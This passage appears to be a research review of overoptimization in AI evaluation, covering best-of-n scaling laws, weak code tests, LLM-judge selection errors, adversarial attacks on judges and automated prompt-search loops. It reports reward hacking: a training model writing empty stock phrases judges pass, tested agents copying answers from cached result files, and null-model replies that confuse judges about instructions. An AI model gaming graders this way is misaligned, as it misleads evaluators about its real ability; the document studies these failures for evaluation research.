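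As proxies grew, with the training data and the answering model held fixed, the coefficient b fell smoothly and the peak gold score rose. Gao and colleagues interpret b mainly as a measure of extremal Goodhart, which would mean that larger proxies were more reliable on unusual answers. They excluded two proxies below 3 million parameters that performed close to chance.

More training data also raised gold scores, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped considerably, but training on the same ones four times didn't. Larger proxies needed nearly as much data as small ones to pass this threshold, which contradicted other results inside OpenAI and may be specific to this setup.

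A 6-billion-parameter answering model gained less from the search than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, because it started from better answers. But both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. If this held in general, an evaluator who gave two models the same judge and search budget would inflate both scores by similar amounts and could still compare them. The result comes from only two model sizes, though, and the programming experiments below suggest that weaker models benefit more from a grader's mistakes.

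Gao and colleagues found that gold scores also rose and then fell when they trained against the proxy with reinforcement learning, and the relationship between proxy and gold scores looked much the same as in best-of-n. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same kind of decline in training methods that use no separate reward model. It also reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but helps less each time. An evaluator who patches a judge after every round of prompt search might expect the same pattern, though the evidence comes from training.

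### How much the proxy's training data can support

Gao and colleagues could describe the effect of proxy size neatly but not the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, keep the square-root rise and add a rule for data. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the largest KL divergence allowed, the best achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

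√min(log M, K).

The two terms are separate upper limits. If the quality of the possible answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a search that stays within divergence K can't gain more than σ√(2K) on average, however good its grader is. This limit has the same square-root shape as the early part of the 2022 curve.

The ceiling from data depends on how many answers are compared, and M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Because the mathematical model treats the answers' qualities as independent, the comparisons give no information about any other answer. The search therefore can't do better than finding the best of the 2M, and the average maximum of that many normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log 2M). A further parameter reduces the count to allow for answers that aren't relevant to the question. Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes within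 a constant factor of the lower of the two ceilings, and show that noisy labels don't change the form of the rule.

Aouad and colleagues ran a larger version of the 2022 experiment. The gold grader was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They took 1,000 questions from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and built 300 pairs of answers to each. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then tested each proxy on 128 new questions with 8,192 answers each, found the n at which the gold score peaked, and plotted the peak against M.

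With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks. Lines in √M and M explained only 80.3% and 57.1%, so returns to data clearly diminish fast. The exact form is less certain, because a line in log M explained 99.0%, and a statistical test couldn't distinguish it from √log M for this proxy. The test did favor √log M for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels.

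Aouad and colleagues also added noise that changed about a third of the labels. The fits then fell to between 94.7% and 96.3%, below the 97% to 99% in their abstract, and plain log M fit slightly better for the smallest proxy. Each fit uses ten values of M.

The formula's success doesn't establish the counting argument behind it. Taken literally, that argument rules out any gain on the 128 test questions, because none of their answers appeared in the training comparisons. The proxies did produce gains, so they must have learned features that carry over from one question to another. The theory represents this transfer only through a loose measure of overlap between questions.

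The rule also differs from the 2022 curve because it gives the best gain available to someone who stops searching at the right point. In the experiment, Aouad and colleagues found that point by looking at the gold scores. The theory's proxy makes ideal use of the comparisons, so its score for an answer equals the answer's expected quality. Searching longer with it can waste effort but can't lower expected quality. The fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from proxies whose scores misestimate expected quality given their data.

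The rule suggests that evaluators should decide how long to search based on how well the grader has learned the gold standard, and that extra labels soon add little. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √log M by only 1.4. This advice applies most directly to trained graders, because an LLM judge works from a written rubric and has no obvious M to put into the formula.

### Programs that pass the tests

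For short programs, a longer list of tests can serve as the trusted grader. Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises. Each exercise comes with a few tests, and other researchers had added many more in HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the proxy and the extended tests as the gold grader. For each model, they collected at least 200 programs per exercise on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, then ran the extended tests on every program that had passed the original ones.

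One exercise asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a function that picks out the positive numbers but also cuts off their decimals. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the extended tests, which included decimals.

More sampling can't raise the share of passing programs that are correct on a given exercise. So if a strong model's first try is correct more often than a weak model's passing programs are, the weak model can't match it with any number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found that this was true of many models when compared with a single try by GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models.

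Stroebl and colleagues also found that weaker models have a higher "false positive rate", and that the relationship is nearly linear across several model families. They define this rate as the share of passing programs that are wrong, not the share of wrong programs that pass, and some of the relationship follows from that definition. Suppose the tests pass 10% of wrong programs, whichever model wrote them. If a strong model is right on 80% of tries and a weak one on 20%, then 98% of the strong model's passing programs will be correct, compared with only 71% of the weak model's. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the exercises less well and so write fragile programs. That may also be true, but their main comparison doesn't separate it from the effect of the definition.

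In either case, the same tests inflate the weaker model's score more. This is hard to reconcile with the nearly equal gaps Gao and colleagues found for their two models. Part of the difference may be that a pass/fail test leaves little room for inflation on exercises a strong model usually solves, whereas a reward model's scores have no such ceiling.

Many exercises had poor tests. Fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct on 70 of the 150 HumanEval exercises that Stroebl and colleagues analyzed, and on 128 of the 321 from MBPP. The relationship between weakness and false passes was steeper when only these exercises were counted.

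#### When another attempt does harm

Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does damage. They gave 1 point for a correct program, subtracted a penalty for a wrong one that passed, and gave 0 points if no program passed. With a penalty of 4 points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they show, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

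Their mathematical model explains why the optimum is so low. It uses rates measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. About 58% of the exercises are easy for Llama, which solves them on 87% of tries and the rest on 13%. The tests pass a quarter of wrong programs and every correct one. The table gives the results of each attempt, assuming every earlier attempt at the exercise failed the tests.

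| Attempt | A correct program passes | A wrong program passes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 56% | 11% |
| Second | 26% | 19% |
| Third | 15% | 21% |

When the first attempt fails the tests, the chance that the exercise is an easy one drops from 58% to 17%. Later attempts are therefore mostly at hard exercises, where the model writes more wrong programs and so has more chances of a false pass. By the third attempt, a false pass is more likely than a real success. If the penalty for a false pass equals the reward for a real success, the model should stop after two attempts.

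The share of wrong programs among those that passed rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B. It rose slowly for Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, so more attempts with them were worthwhile when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

The penalties reflect the point of view of someone who will use the program. If a false alarm does little harm, an evaluator could rationally make many more attempts. The table still helps that evaluator interpret the results, because a task that a model first solves on its 50th attempt deserves a closer look than one it solves on its first.

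### Choosing among answers to the same question

Search can also fail to select a correct answer it has generated because the grader barely distinguishes between the candidates. Iyengar notes that in the *Large Language Monkeys* experiments, the chance that at least one sample was correct kept rising with more samples, but the success rate when choosing a sample by reward model or majority vote stopped improving at a much lower level.

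*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured how much of the available gain selecting answers with an LLM judge achieves. The data covered 5,000 user questions from Chatbot Arena, with four answers to each from Llama models. GPT-5, the judge, scored each answer from 0 to 100. The trusted scores were the reference scores that came with the data.

Over all the answers, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Many teams would take this as a sign that the judge was good enough to use. But when the judge's favorite of the four answers was compared with the reference scores, it turned out to be the best one only 31.6% of the time, against 25% for a random choice. Landesberg summarizes the loss in a measure called recovery:

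recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best choice − quality of a random choice).

Recovery was 21.0%, so best-of-4 with this judge lost about four fifths of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought.

The overall correlation is misleading because it mixes agreement about which questions are easier with agreement about which answers to the same question are better. Suppose all answers to an easy question deserve about 90 and all answers to a hard one about 40. A judge that gives every answer to the easy question 90 and every answer to the hard one 40 will correlate almost perfectly with the reference scores, but it will be useless for best-of-n, which only compares answers to the same question.

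To isolate the useful part of the agreement, Landesberg subtracted each question's average score from its individual scores, separately for the judge and the reference. The correlation between the remainders, called the within-prompt correlation, was 0.27. Differences between questions accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, so most of the overall agreement was about which questions had good answers.

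The choice of candidate answers can make a judge look much better than it is. The dataset also included a deliberately bad answer to each question. Adding these answers raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the four serious answers. A validation set for a judge should therefore contain answers as close in quality as those the search will produce.

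Recalibrating the scores doesn't help either. Landesberg adjusted five judges' scores to match the reference scale better while keeping their order. The overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery hardly changed because an adjustment that preserves the order can't change which answer ranks first.

#### Why ties matter

The judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. As a result, it gave two answers to the same question the same score in 67% of comparisons, and more than one answer shared the top score in 99% of cases. The choice among those answers is random.

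Landesberg gives the example of four answers with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Choosing the best answer gives 0.90. If the judge gives all four the same score, the average result is about 0.74, the same as choosing at random.

Asking the judge to compare two answers directly avoids most ties. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, scoring the answers one at a time produced ties in 59.8% of pairs and a recovery of 21.1%. When the judge compared the answers directly and could still declare a tie, ties fell to 3.9% and recovery rose to 61.2%. On pairs where the separate scores had tied but the reference scores differed, the direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time when it chose a winner, so the judge could evidently detect differences that its numerical scores didn't record.

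These figures come from choosing between two answers, which is easier than choosing among four. In 500 of the pairs, one answer was deliberately unhelpful, which raised the overall recovery. In a stricter test that compared every possible pair among four answers, direct comparison had lower recovery than separate scores (12.3% against 26.2% with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and 68.6% against 79.8% with GPT-5). These tests used only 100 and 40 questions, respectively. Recovery with separate scores was also much higher in the GPT-5 test than in the main experiment (79.8% against 21.0%), so neither number should be treated as a general property of GPT-5 as a judge.

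Ties are only part of the problem. On a sample of 500 questions, Landesberg had the judge score each answer five times and averaged the scores. The share of questions with a tie at the top fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Landesberg also rounded the scores to 20 levels, found no change in recovery, and takes this as evidence that coarse scores are only part of the explanation. That test is weak because the judge was already using only about 20 values. Repeated scoring is more convincing evidence because it removed most of the ties but left most of the errors.

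#### Other judges and other data

The gap between overall and within-prompt correlation appeared with all five judges in a further test on a shared sample of 500 questions.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
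| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

LLM judges differ a great deal. The newest model in the table did far better than the rest, and evaluators now have access to even stronger ones, so the low recovery in the main experiment isn't a fixed limit on what LLM judges can do.

The pattern also held in mathematics, where the reference is whether the answer is correct. On 512 problems, the overall correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30 and recovery was about 30%. A pilot with 24 questions came closest to ordinary best-of-n, because all four answers to each question came from the same model and prompt. Its overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. The pilot is too small to give a reliable figure, but it suggests that selection gets harder when the candidates resemble one another.

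Landesberg studied a single round of selection among a few answers. The reported score was the highest of several judge scores, but true quality improved little. With only one round and a few answers, the results don't show the more serious failure, in which true quality falls as search continues.

In prompt search, an evaluator who compares 100 instructions on the same 50 tasks compares average scores, so differences in task difficulty cancel out, and ties and random errors partly cancel. Given enough tasks, a judge that is weak at ranking responses to the same task could still identify the better instruction. But it will fail if one instruction produces a style that it consistently overrates.

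### What the gold grader can miss

All these experiments compare the optimized score with the score from a second grader, which also makes mistakes. In the riddle experiment, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes that let in water and damage vehicles. Its score from the gold model, the second grader, was 0.55, higher than the 0.48 for the correct answer, "A sponge".

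Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it captures the mismatch between the proxy and the gold grader's labels, but not the mismatch between those labels and what people want. If the two graders share a mistake, a search can exploit it and the experiment will record an improvement, so the measured inflation can be too low. Shared mistakes are likely in this setup because both graders were GPT-3 models and the proxy learned from the gold grader's labels. Aouad and colleagues used proxies from a different model family than their gold grader, but those proxies still learned from the gold grader's labels, and the paper leaves human preferences for future work.

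A faulty gold grader can also make inflation look too high. Some of the extended programming tests had bugs, and on 28 MBPP exercises every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. The main cause was a checking function that crashed on very large numbers. Counting those programs as false passes would have attributed errors in the extended tests to the original ones, so Stroebl and colleagues removed the exercises. They also removed 29 MBPP exercises and 14 HumanEval exercises where some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. Their rule for spotting bugs was strict, so subtler faults could remain. Likewise, Landesberg describes the reference scores in the main experiment as proxies for true quality.

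The tasks are also very different from those in safety evaluations. They are chat questions, school-style mathematics and functions a few lines long. Someone can read a chat answer in a minute, and an extended test suite runs in seconds, so researchers can get gold scores for thousands of outputs. An agent that tries to break into a computer network may take hundreds of steps, and an expert may need hours to decide whether it succeeded. A grader of such work can make errors that don't arise with short answers, such as accepting the agent's own report that a step worked.

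Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and warned that the scaling laws might break down once models could. Current agents are much more capable than the GPT-3 models of 2022, so the coefficients from those experiments shouldn't be applied to them.

Most agent evaluations stay at the low end of these curves because runs are expensive. An evaluator who can afford ten runs of a long task reaches a KL divergence of only 1.4 through best-of-n selection, and at that point in the 2022 experiments the average gold score was generally still rising. But the evaluator has often already spent weeks adjusting the prompt and scaffold, and the best-of-n formula doesn't count that search.

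## Adversarial tests of LLM judges

The experiments so far searched among answers that a model would write anyway. In an adversarial test, the researcher looks for any text, even nonsense, that raises a judge's score without improving the answer. Attackers have also exploited the checking code of agent benchmarks, but an LLM judge has an extra weakness, because it may follow instructions hidden in the answer it is marking. A successful attack proves that bad answers with high scores exist, but not that an ordinary prompt search would find them.

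### Short phrases and a model that never answers

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for a short phrase that would raise the score of any text it followed. They built the phrase word by word from an English word list, using scores from FlanT5-xl, a small open model. One search used only 40 summaries, and a separate search used 24 chat replies. On texts not used in the search, four-word phrases raised FlanT5-xl's average overall-quality score from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5 for summaries, and from 2.93 to 4.63 for chat replies.

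They then tried the phrases on Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, three judges that had not been used in the search. The phrases worked well on chat replies, especially when the judge was scoring how well a reply continued the conversation, but results on summaries were mixed. Shorter phrases raised GPT-3.5's scores more than longer ones did, possibly because the longer ones had begun to overfit to FlanT5-xl.

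Raina and colleagues also tried to detect the phrases using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Their detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.70 and 0.82. This is less impressive than it sounds, because half the test texts contained an attack phrase, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 0.67.

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant reply to every question. They used three chat benchmarks, all with GPT-4-1106-Preview as the judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto, the judge compares each reply with one from the same or an earlier version of GPT-4. On MT-Bench, it scores each reply out of 10.

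| Benchmark | Null model, hand-built reply | Null model, after search | Best verified real model (before October 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' preference for long answers. The null model's reply was short, so the correction raised its win rate on AlpacaEval from a raw 76.9%.

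The reply worked by confusing the judge about which parts of its input were instructions and which were answers. Zheng and colleagues also tried simple persuasion, using replies containing self-praise or claims to meet the grading criteria, but these had win rates below 1% with the same judge. A word search in the style of Raina and colleagues produced a win rate of 0.0%.

The attack was also specific to its judge. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the hand-built reply had a win rate of 13.5% on AlpacaEval and the optimized version only 0.4%, so the search had tuned the reply to GPT-4's weaknesses. With Llama-3-8B as the judge, the hand-built reply's win rate was 2.9%, perhaps because weaker models follow instructions less reliably. A longer search against Llama-3-8B raised the win rate with that judge to 95.4%.

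### Judges with a reference answer

An LLM judge can be fooled even when it only has to check whether a reply agrees with a reference answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this during an ordinary training run, which they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their judge, the open model Qwen2.5-72B, compared each reply with a reference solution. The model in training stopped solving problems and began to write short stock phrases that introduce a solution without giving one, and the judge kept marking them correct.

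Zhao and colleagues then gave ten empty replies of this kind, including punctuation marks and a blank, to other judges on five sets of questions. None of the replies contains an answer, so every pass is a false positive.

| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest rate for any reply and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
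| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1, a reasoning model | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained as a grader | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with added examples of empty replies | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Standard validation would not have exposed the problem. On ordinary answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did (0.88 against 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement). Yet it passed two thirds of the empty replies, which is another case of extremal Goodhart.

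Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote of five verdicts did not reliably help. It lowered the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question, so that the judge saw only the reply and the reference, cut the larger model's average rate from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions. A judge often needs to see such questions to mark the answers.

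Retraining worked best. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled them wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. The resulting judge rejected nearly all the empty replies, although none of the ten was in its training data, and its agreement with people was still 0.90. The table shows that most of the improvement came from the ordinary grading examples, which took the 7-billion-parameter model from 12.6% to 1.1%. The repair also covers only the kinds of reply they tested, and they leave open whether similar judges would wrongly accept phrases from the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the result.

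### Reasoning judges and defenses

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 attacks and 8 defenses on judges that included GPT-5 and two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. The researchers applied each attack to deliberately poor answers that they had checked by hand. The average success rate across seven attacks was 82.8% against GPT-5, 92.1% against gpt-oss-120B and 71.3% against GPT-4o. The reasoning models had no consistent advantage.

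These rates make the attacks look more damaging than they are. Li and colleagues count a success whenever the change in the judge's score exceeds the change in a separate measure of quality, however slightly. An attack that makes the answer worse therefore counts as a success if the judge's score stays the same. The effect on GPT-5 averaged 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. For gpt-oss-120B it averaged 0.26, and one attack reached 0.86. So GPT-5 was easy to influence slightly, while gpt-oss-120B sometimes failed badly. These numbers may not apply to the stronger judges released since.

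The judge's instructions strongly affected how well attacks worked. When Mistral-7B compared translations, one attack made it fail to choose the better one 37.5% of the time under one standard template and 96.3% under another. Li and colleagues searched for a safer template and cut the rate to 14.2%. But OpenChat-3.5, the model they used in the search, resisted attacks better under one of the standard templates.

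Every defense also disrupted the scoring of honest answers. In the translation tests, about 60% of attacks succeeded without any defense. Splitting the text into unusual fragments before the judge read it reduced the success rate to 17%, but preserved only 30% of the judge's normal scoring. A second language model that screened answers for manipulation reduced the rate to 27%, but rejected a third of the honest answers. Zheng and colleagues found that random changes to the characters of the null model's reply could stop it from winning, but the same changes ruined the scores of normal answers.

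Reasoning judges may also fail under sustained optimization. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that models trained with reasoning judges score higher with a gold-standard judge than models trained with non-reasoning judges. But with enough training, Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, found adversarial patterns that raised its scores from gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. A high score from a stronger judge therefore doesn't prove that the training improved the answers.

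### Absolute scores and pairwise comparisons

Raina and colleagues found that judges resist attack phrases better when they compare two answers than when they score one. When FlanT5-xl compared answers, four-word phrases raised the attacked text's average chance of winning from 50% to between 51% and 57%. The researchers argue that a phrase has to work against whatever answer appears beside it, which makes a universal phrase harder to find. They recommended comparison as a defense but did not test whether the phrases aimed at comparisons transferred to larger judges.

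Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found the opposite with fluent text, where pairwise judgments were easier to sway than absolute scores. For each pair of chat answers, a language model rewrote the one the judge had rejected to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and the judge decided again. The judges changed their preference in about 35% of cases with pairwise comparison, but in only 9% with absolute scores. The four judges were Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones did no better overall.

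Part of the difference comes from ties. In a second test, the judges had to assess only whether answers followed formatting instructions, and both answers always did. Absolute scoring correctly gave a tie in 85% to 93% of cases. In pairwise comparison, the judges were allowed to declare a tie but did so in only 2% to 7% of cases, and they decided many of the others on style. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that repeating a pairwise comparison often changed the verdict when GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini gave the two answers nearly the same score. Some of the 35% may therefore reflect close calls that any rewrite could have changed.

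The two findings are compatible if the result depends on the kind of text. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) likewise summarizes earlier work as showing that pairwise judges are more biased toward length and tone, while judges that mark one answer at a time are more easily fooled by adversarial text. Pairwise comparison is still not a reliable defense against deliberate attacks, since the null model won two pairwise benchmarks. In translation tests by Li and colleagues, the strongest attack made judges fail to prefer the good answer in 51% of comparisons, about as often as a coin toss would.

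An evaluator's search mostly produces fluent text, so the results on style are more relevant, and they favor absolute scores. But Landesberg found that absolute scores often tie when one answer is better, and that pairwise comparison can detect the difference. The same sensitivity can also make a pairwise judge respond to a more confident tone.

### Can ordinary search reach these failures?

An evaluator who just samples answers can find an exploit only if the model sometimes writes it. If a model wrote an effective nonsense phrase once in a billion answers, a search over 10,000 answers would have about a one in 100,000 chance of finding it. Many phrases may be effective, which would raise the odds, but fluent models rarely write strings of unrelated words.

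Empty replies are much easier to reach. Suppose an agent returns a blank on 1% of attempts because it runs out of time. After 100 attempts at a problem it can't solve, it has a 63% chance of having returned at least one blank. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Claude 4 Sonnet passed a blank reply on 57.7% of the problems in one mathematics set. If a judge always passed blanks on that share of problems, the evaluator would credit the agent with solving about 37% of the problems it can't solve. Failing every empty output would prevent this error, but the judge could still pass a stock phrase.

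An evaluator could match the search budgets used in the adversarial tests. Zheng and colleagues optimized their AlpacaEval reply for 384 steps on 10 questions, which takes at least 3,840 judgments. An evaluator who tries 100 prompts on 50 tasks makes 5,000. The two searches differ in where they start and what they can change. Zheng and colleagues started with a reply that already had a 76.8% win rate. Their search edited that reply directly, one fragment of text at a time, and didn't have to keep it readable. Prompt search changes the instructions, and the tested model still has to write the answers.

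A reply that starts with a low score can still be optimized to get a high one. With Llama-3-8B as the judge, the search raised a reply's score from 2.9% to 95.4%. It ran for 8,192 steps on 8 questions, which required at least 65,536 judgments. An automated search of that size is affordable with a cheap judge.

The success of a search also depends on how detailed the feedback is. Pass-or-fail results don't distinguish an attack that almost works from one that fails completely. Zheng and colleagues used the probability that the judge would choose their reply, so the search could keep changes that raised it slightly, even before the reply started to win. Scores out of 10 or 100 provide some of the same guidance.

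In a test that resembles an evaluator's automated loop, Li and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite one flawed answer using scores from PAI-Judge, a commercial service from Alibaba, without access to the judge's internals. The rewriting alone did not consistently inflate the score. When they padded the answer with irrelevant text, the scores became erratic. The overall score was about 8 out of 10 at a length of 2,000 characters, while a second version of the service gave about 1 at some other lengths. The test used a single answer, so it is weak evidence that score-guided rewriting is safe. In their wider benchmark, attacks that rewrote whole answers using the judge's feedback worked better than those that searched over individual words.

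Many prompt optimizers also use the judge's written reasons. None of these studies separates the effect of reasons from the effect of scores, but reasons should make both good and bad changes easier to find. Scores show which prompt did better, while reasons can show what to change. If the judge's reasons cite an answer's "thorough discussion of limitations" as a strength, the optimizer can add an instruction to include such a discussion in every answer, whether or not the rest is correct.

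The training results show that optimization can lead to serious failures without an attacker. Nobody told the model in Zhao and colleagues' experiment to write empty replies. These results make it plausible that prompt search also finds exploits by accident, but they don't show how often, because training can amplify rare behavior and an evaluator's search can't.

### The milder failures that fluent search can find

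Evaluator search can produce long, confident answers far more easily than nonsense phrases, because one line in a prompt can change the style of almost every answer without relying on a rare sample. That line can be an instruction such as "be thorough and decisive", which a careful evaluator might write for good reasons.

Preferring longer answers is sometimes reasonable, because they may contain more of what the question asked for. People often prefer them too. In human-labeled comparisons reported by Zheng and colleagues, people favored the longer answer with a probability of 0.64, GPT-4 with 0.68 and Llama-3-70B with 0.78. A human check that relies on general impressions could therefore repeat part of the judge's bias.

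It is less clear whether using the rubric's vocabulary fools LLM judges. GPT-4 almost never preferred replies that merely claimed to be accurate, relevant and complete, but those replies contained no answer and were compared with real ones. A wrong answer that addresses every heading of the rubric is harder to dismiss, and at least one automated search has ended up copying the rubric's vocabulary. Perplexity filters are unlikely to catch such answers, which read naturally.

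These effects are usually too small to make a worthless answer win, but prompt search often compares prompts of nearly equal quality. If the best prompts truly differ by two percentage points and a confident style adds five points to the judge's score, the evaluator will keep a prompt that produces confident answers over a slightly better one that doesn't.

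## Reports from automated prompt and scaffold search

In an automated search, a program does the evaluator's trial and error. The reports below come mostly from people building products or benchmarks, but an evaluator who automates elicitation would use the same kind of search.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on several months of running loops that automatically rewrite prompts for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. This is a field report, separate from the mathematical paper discussed earlier. Each round of the main loop has six steps:

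1. Run: a coordinating agent runs the current prompt on all the training cases.
2. Grade: an LLM judge or a scoring script passes or fails each output.
3. Diagnose: a second model reads the failed cases and suggests a cause.
4. Rewrite: a third model drafts a small patch to the prompt, usually at most two changed instructions and one new example.
5. Review: fixed rules check the patch, and then an LLM reviewer reads it.
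6. Keep or discard: the coordinator applies the patch, runs the cases again and keeps the patch if the pass rate is at least as high as before.

Grading errors enter at step 2. If the judge wrongly passes an output, the diagnosing model never receives that case, so the fault stays in the prompt. If the judge wrongly fails a good output, the loop revises the prompt to change behavior that was already good. In one run, a corrupted label led the search to delete correct compliance rules.

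Step 6 then keeps the error in place. Suppose a prompt solves 50 of 100 cases, and the judge wrongly passes another 15 because of a stock phrase in the answers. A later patch removes the phrase, and the new prompt solves 60 cases. If the judge makes no other mistakes, the new prompt scores 60% against the old prompt's 65%, so the loop discards it and builds every later patch on the prompt with the stock phrase.

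### What went wrong in Wahi's loops

Wahi used ten test suites with 9 to 100 cases each. Nine covered legal and commercial documents, and the tenth covered 54 code repositories. The evidence is limited because Wahi is the only author and designed the system, all the models came from one company's model family, and each pass rate comes from a single run. The report lists eleven kinds of failure that came up during other work, so it can't show how common they are. In a run on the largest suite, none of the safeguards activated.

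#### Copying the judge's vocabulary

In seven of the suites, an agent had to decide whether a contract clause broke a rule, quote the offending text and explain the problem. An LLM judge compared the explanation with one from a human reviewer and gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The search added an instruction to begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The share of explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

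Of the failures Wahi describes, this one most resembles what could happen in an evaluator's own prompt search. The search made only permitted edits, and the tested agent followed its instructions. New test cases marked by the same judge would probably not have exposed the problem.

The size of the jump is less certain. These seven suites have 9 to 19 cases each. In a single run of that size, 23.1% must be 3 out of 13 and 80.0% must be out of 5, 10 or 15, so the two figures come from different numbers of cases unless Wahi pooled several suites. The report also gives no figures for the unchanged precision.

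#### A judge with no rubric

A second loop tuned an LLM judge that rated code from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability. The search rewrote the judge's instructions to reduce the mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's ratings and the reference scores.

In an early version, the search replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge wrote prose without ratings, and the software that read its output silently entered a 3 for every quality. The error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the search promoted the placeholder as the best candidate.

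A program that gives every repository the same rating can have the lowest mean absolute error, even though it can't tell good code from bad. Suppose four repositories deserve 2, 3, 3 and 4. A judge that rates them 4, 4, 5 and 5 has an error of 1.5, while a program that always answers 3 has an error of 0.5. An evaluator can guard against this by calculating the error of the best constant answer before the search starts. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the failure, although a table in the same report includes it among the automatic rejections.

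#### Reading the answer key

In some early runs, the tested agents could read a folder of results from previous evaluations. They found the expected answer for the current case there and copied it. Wahi then deleted the old results, removed the agents' file tools and reran six suites.

| Suite | Cases | Score with cached answers | Score in clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contract analysis | 47 | 100% | 68.1% |
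| Co-employment risk | 19 | 100% | 78.9% |
| Template completeness | 18 | 100% | 83.3% |
| Scope misclassification | 17 | 100% | 35.3% |
| Deliverables language | 17 | 100% | 70.6% |
| Policy placement | 9 | 100% | 88.9% |

A faulty answer key accidentally exposed the cheating. In one of the suite's 47 cases, the key required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. The agents passed the case, although no honest reading of the contract would produce that answer.

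Here the tested model, not the evaluator's search, found the shortcut. The leak would also make a search useless, because every prompt that lets the agent find the answers scores 100%. Scores would no longer distinguish good prompts from bad ones, and the loop would keep any patch that leaves the shortcut intact.

Wahi calls the 68% the true capability, but it may be too low. The clean runs removed the file tools along with the answers, but some prompts still told the agent to read a reference file first. In one clean baseline, this conflict caused four cases to time out until Wahi moved an overriding instruction to the top of the section.

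#### Agreement that didn't last

The judge-tuning loop reached 80% exact agreement with human ratings on a subset of 15 repositories. On all 54, the same instructions reached 51.9%. The full set includes the 15, so agreement on the rest was probably even lower. If the same 12 matched again, the judge agreed with the reference on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. (Elsewhere the report gives the size of the subset as ten, which would make this about 45%.)

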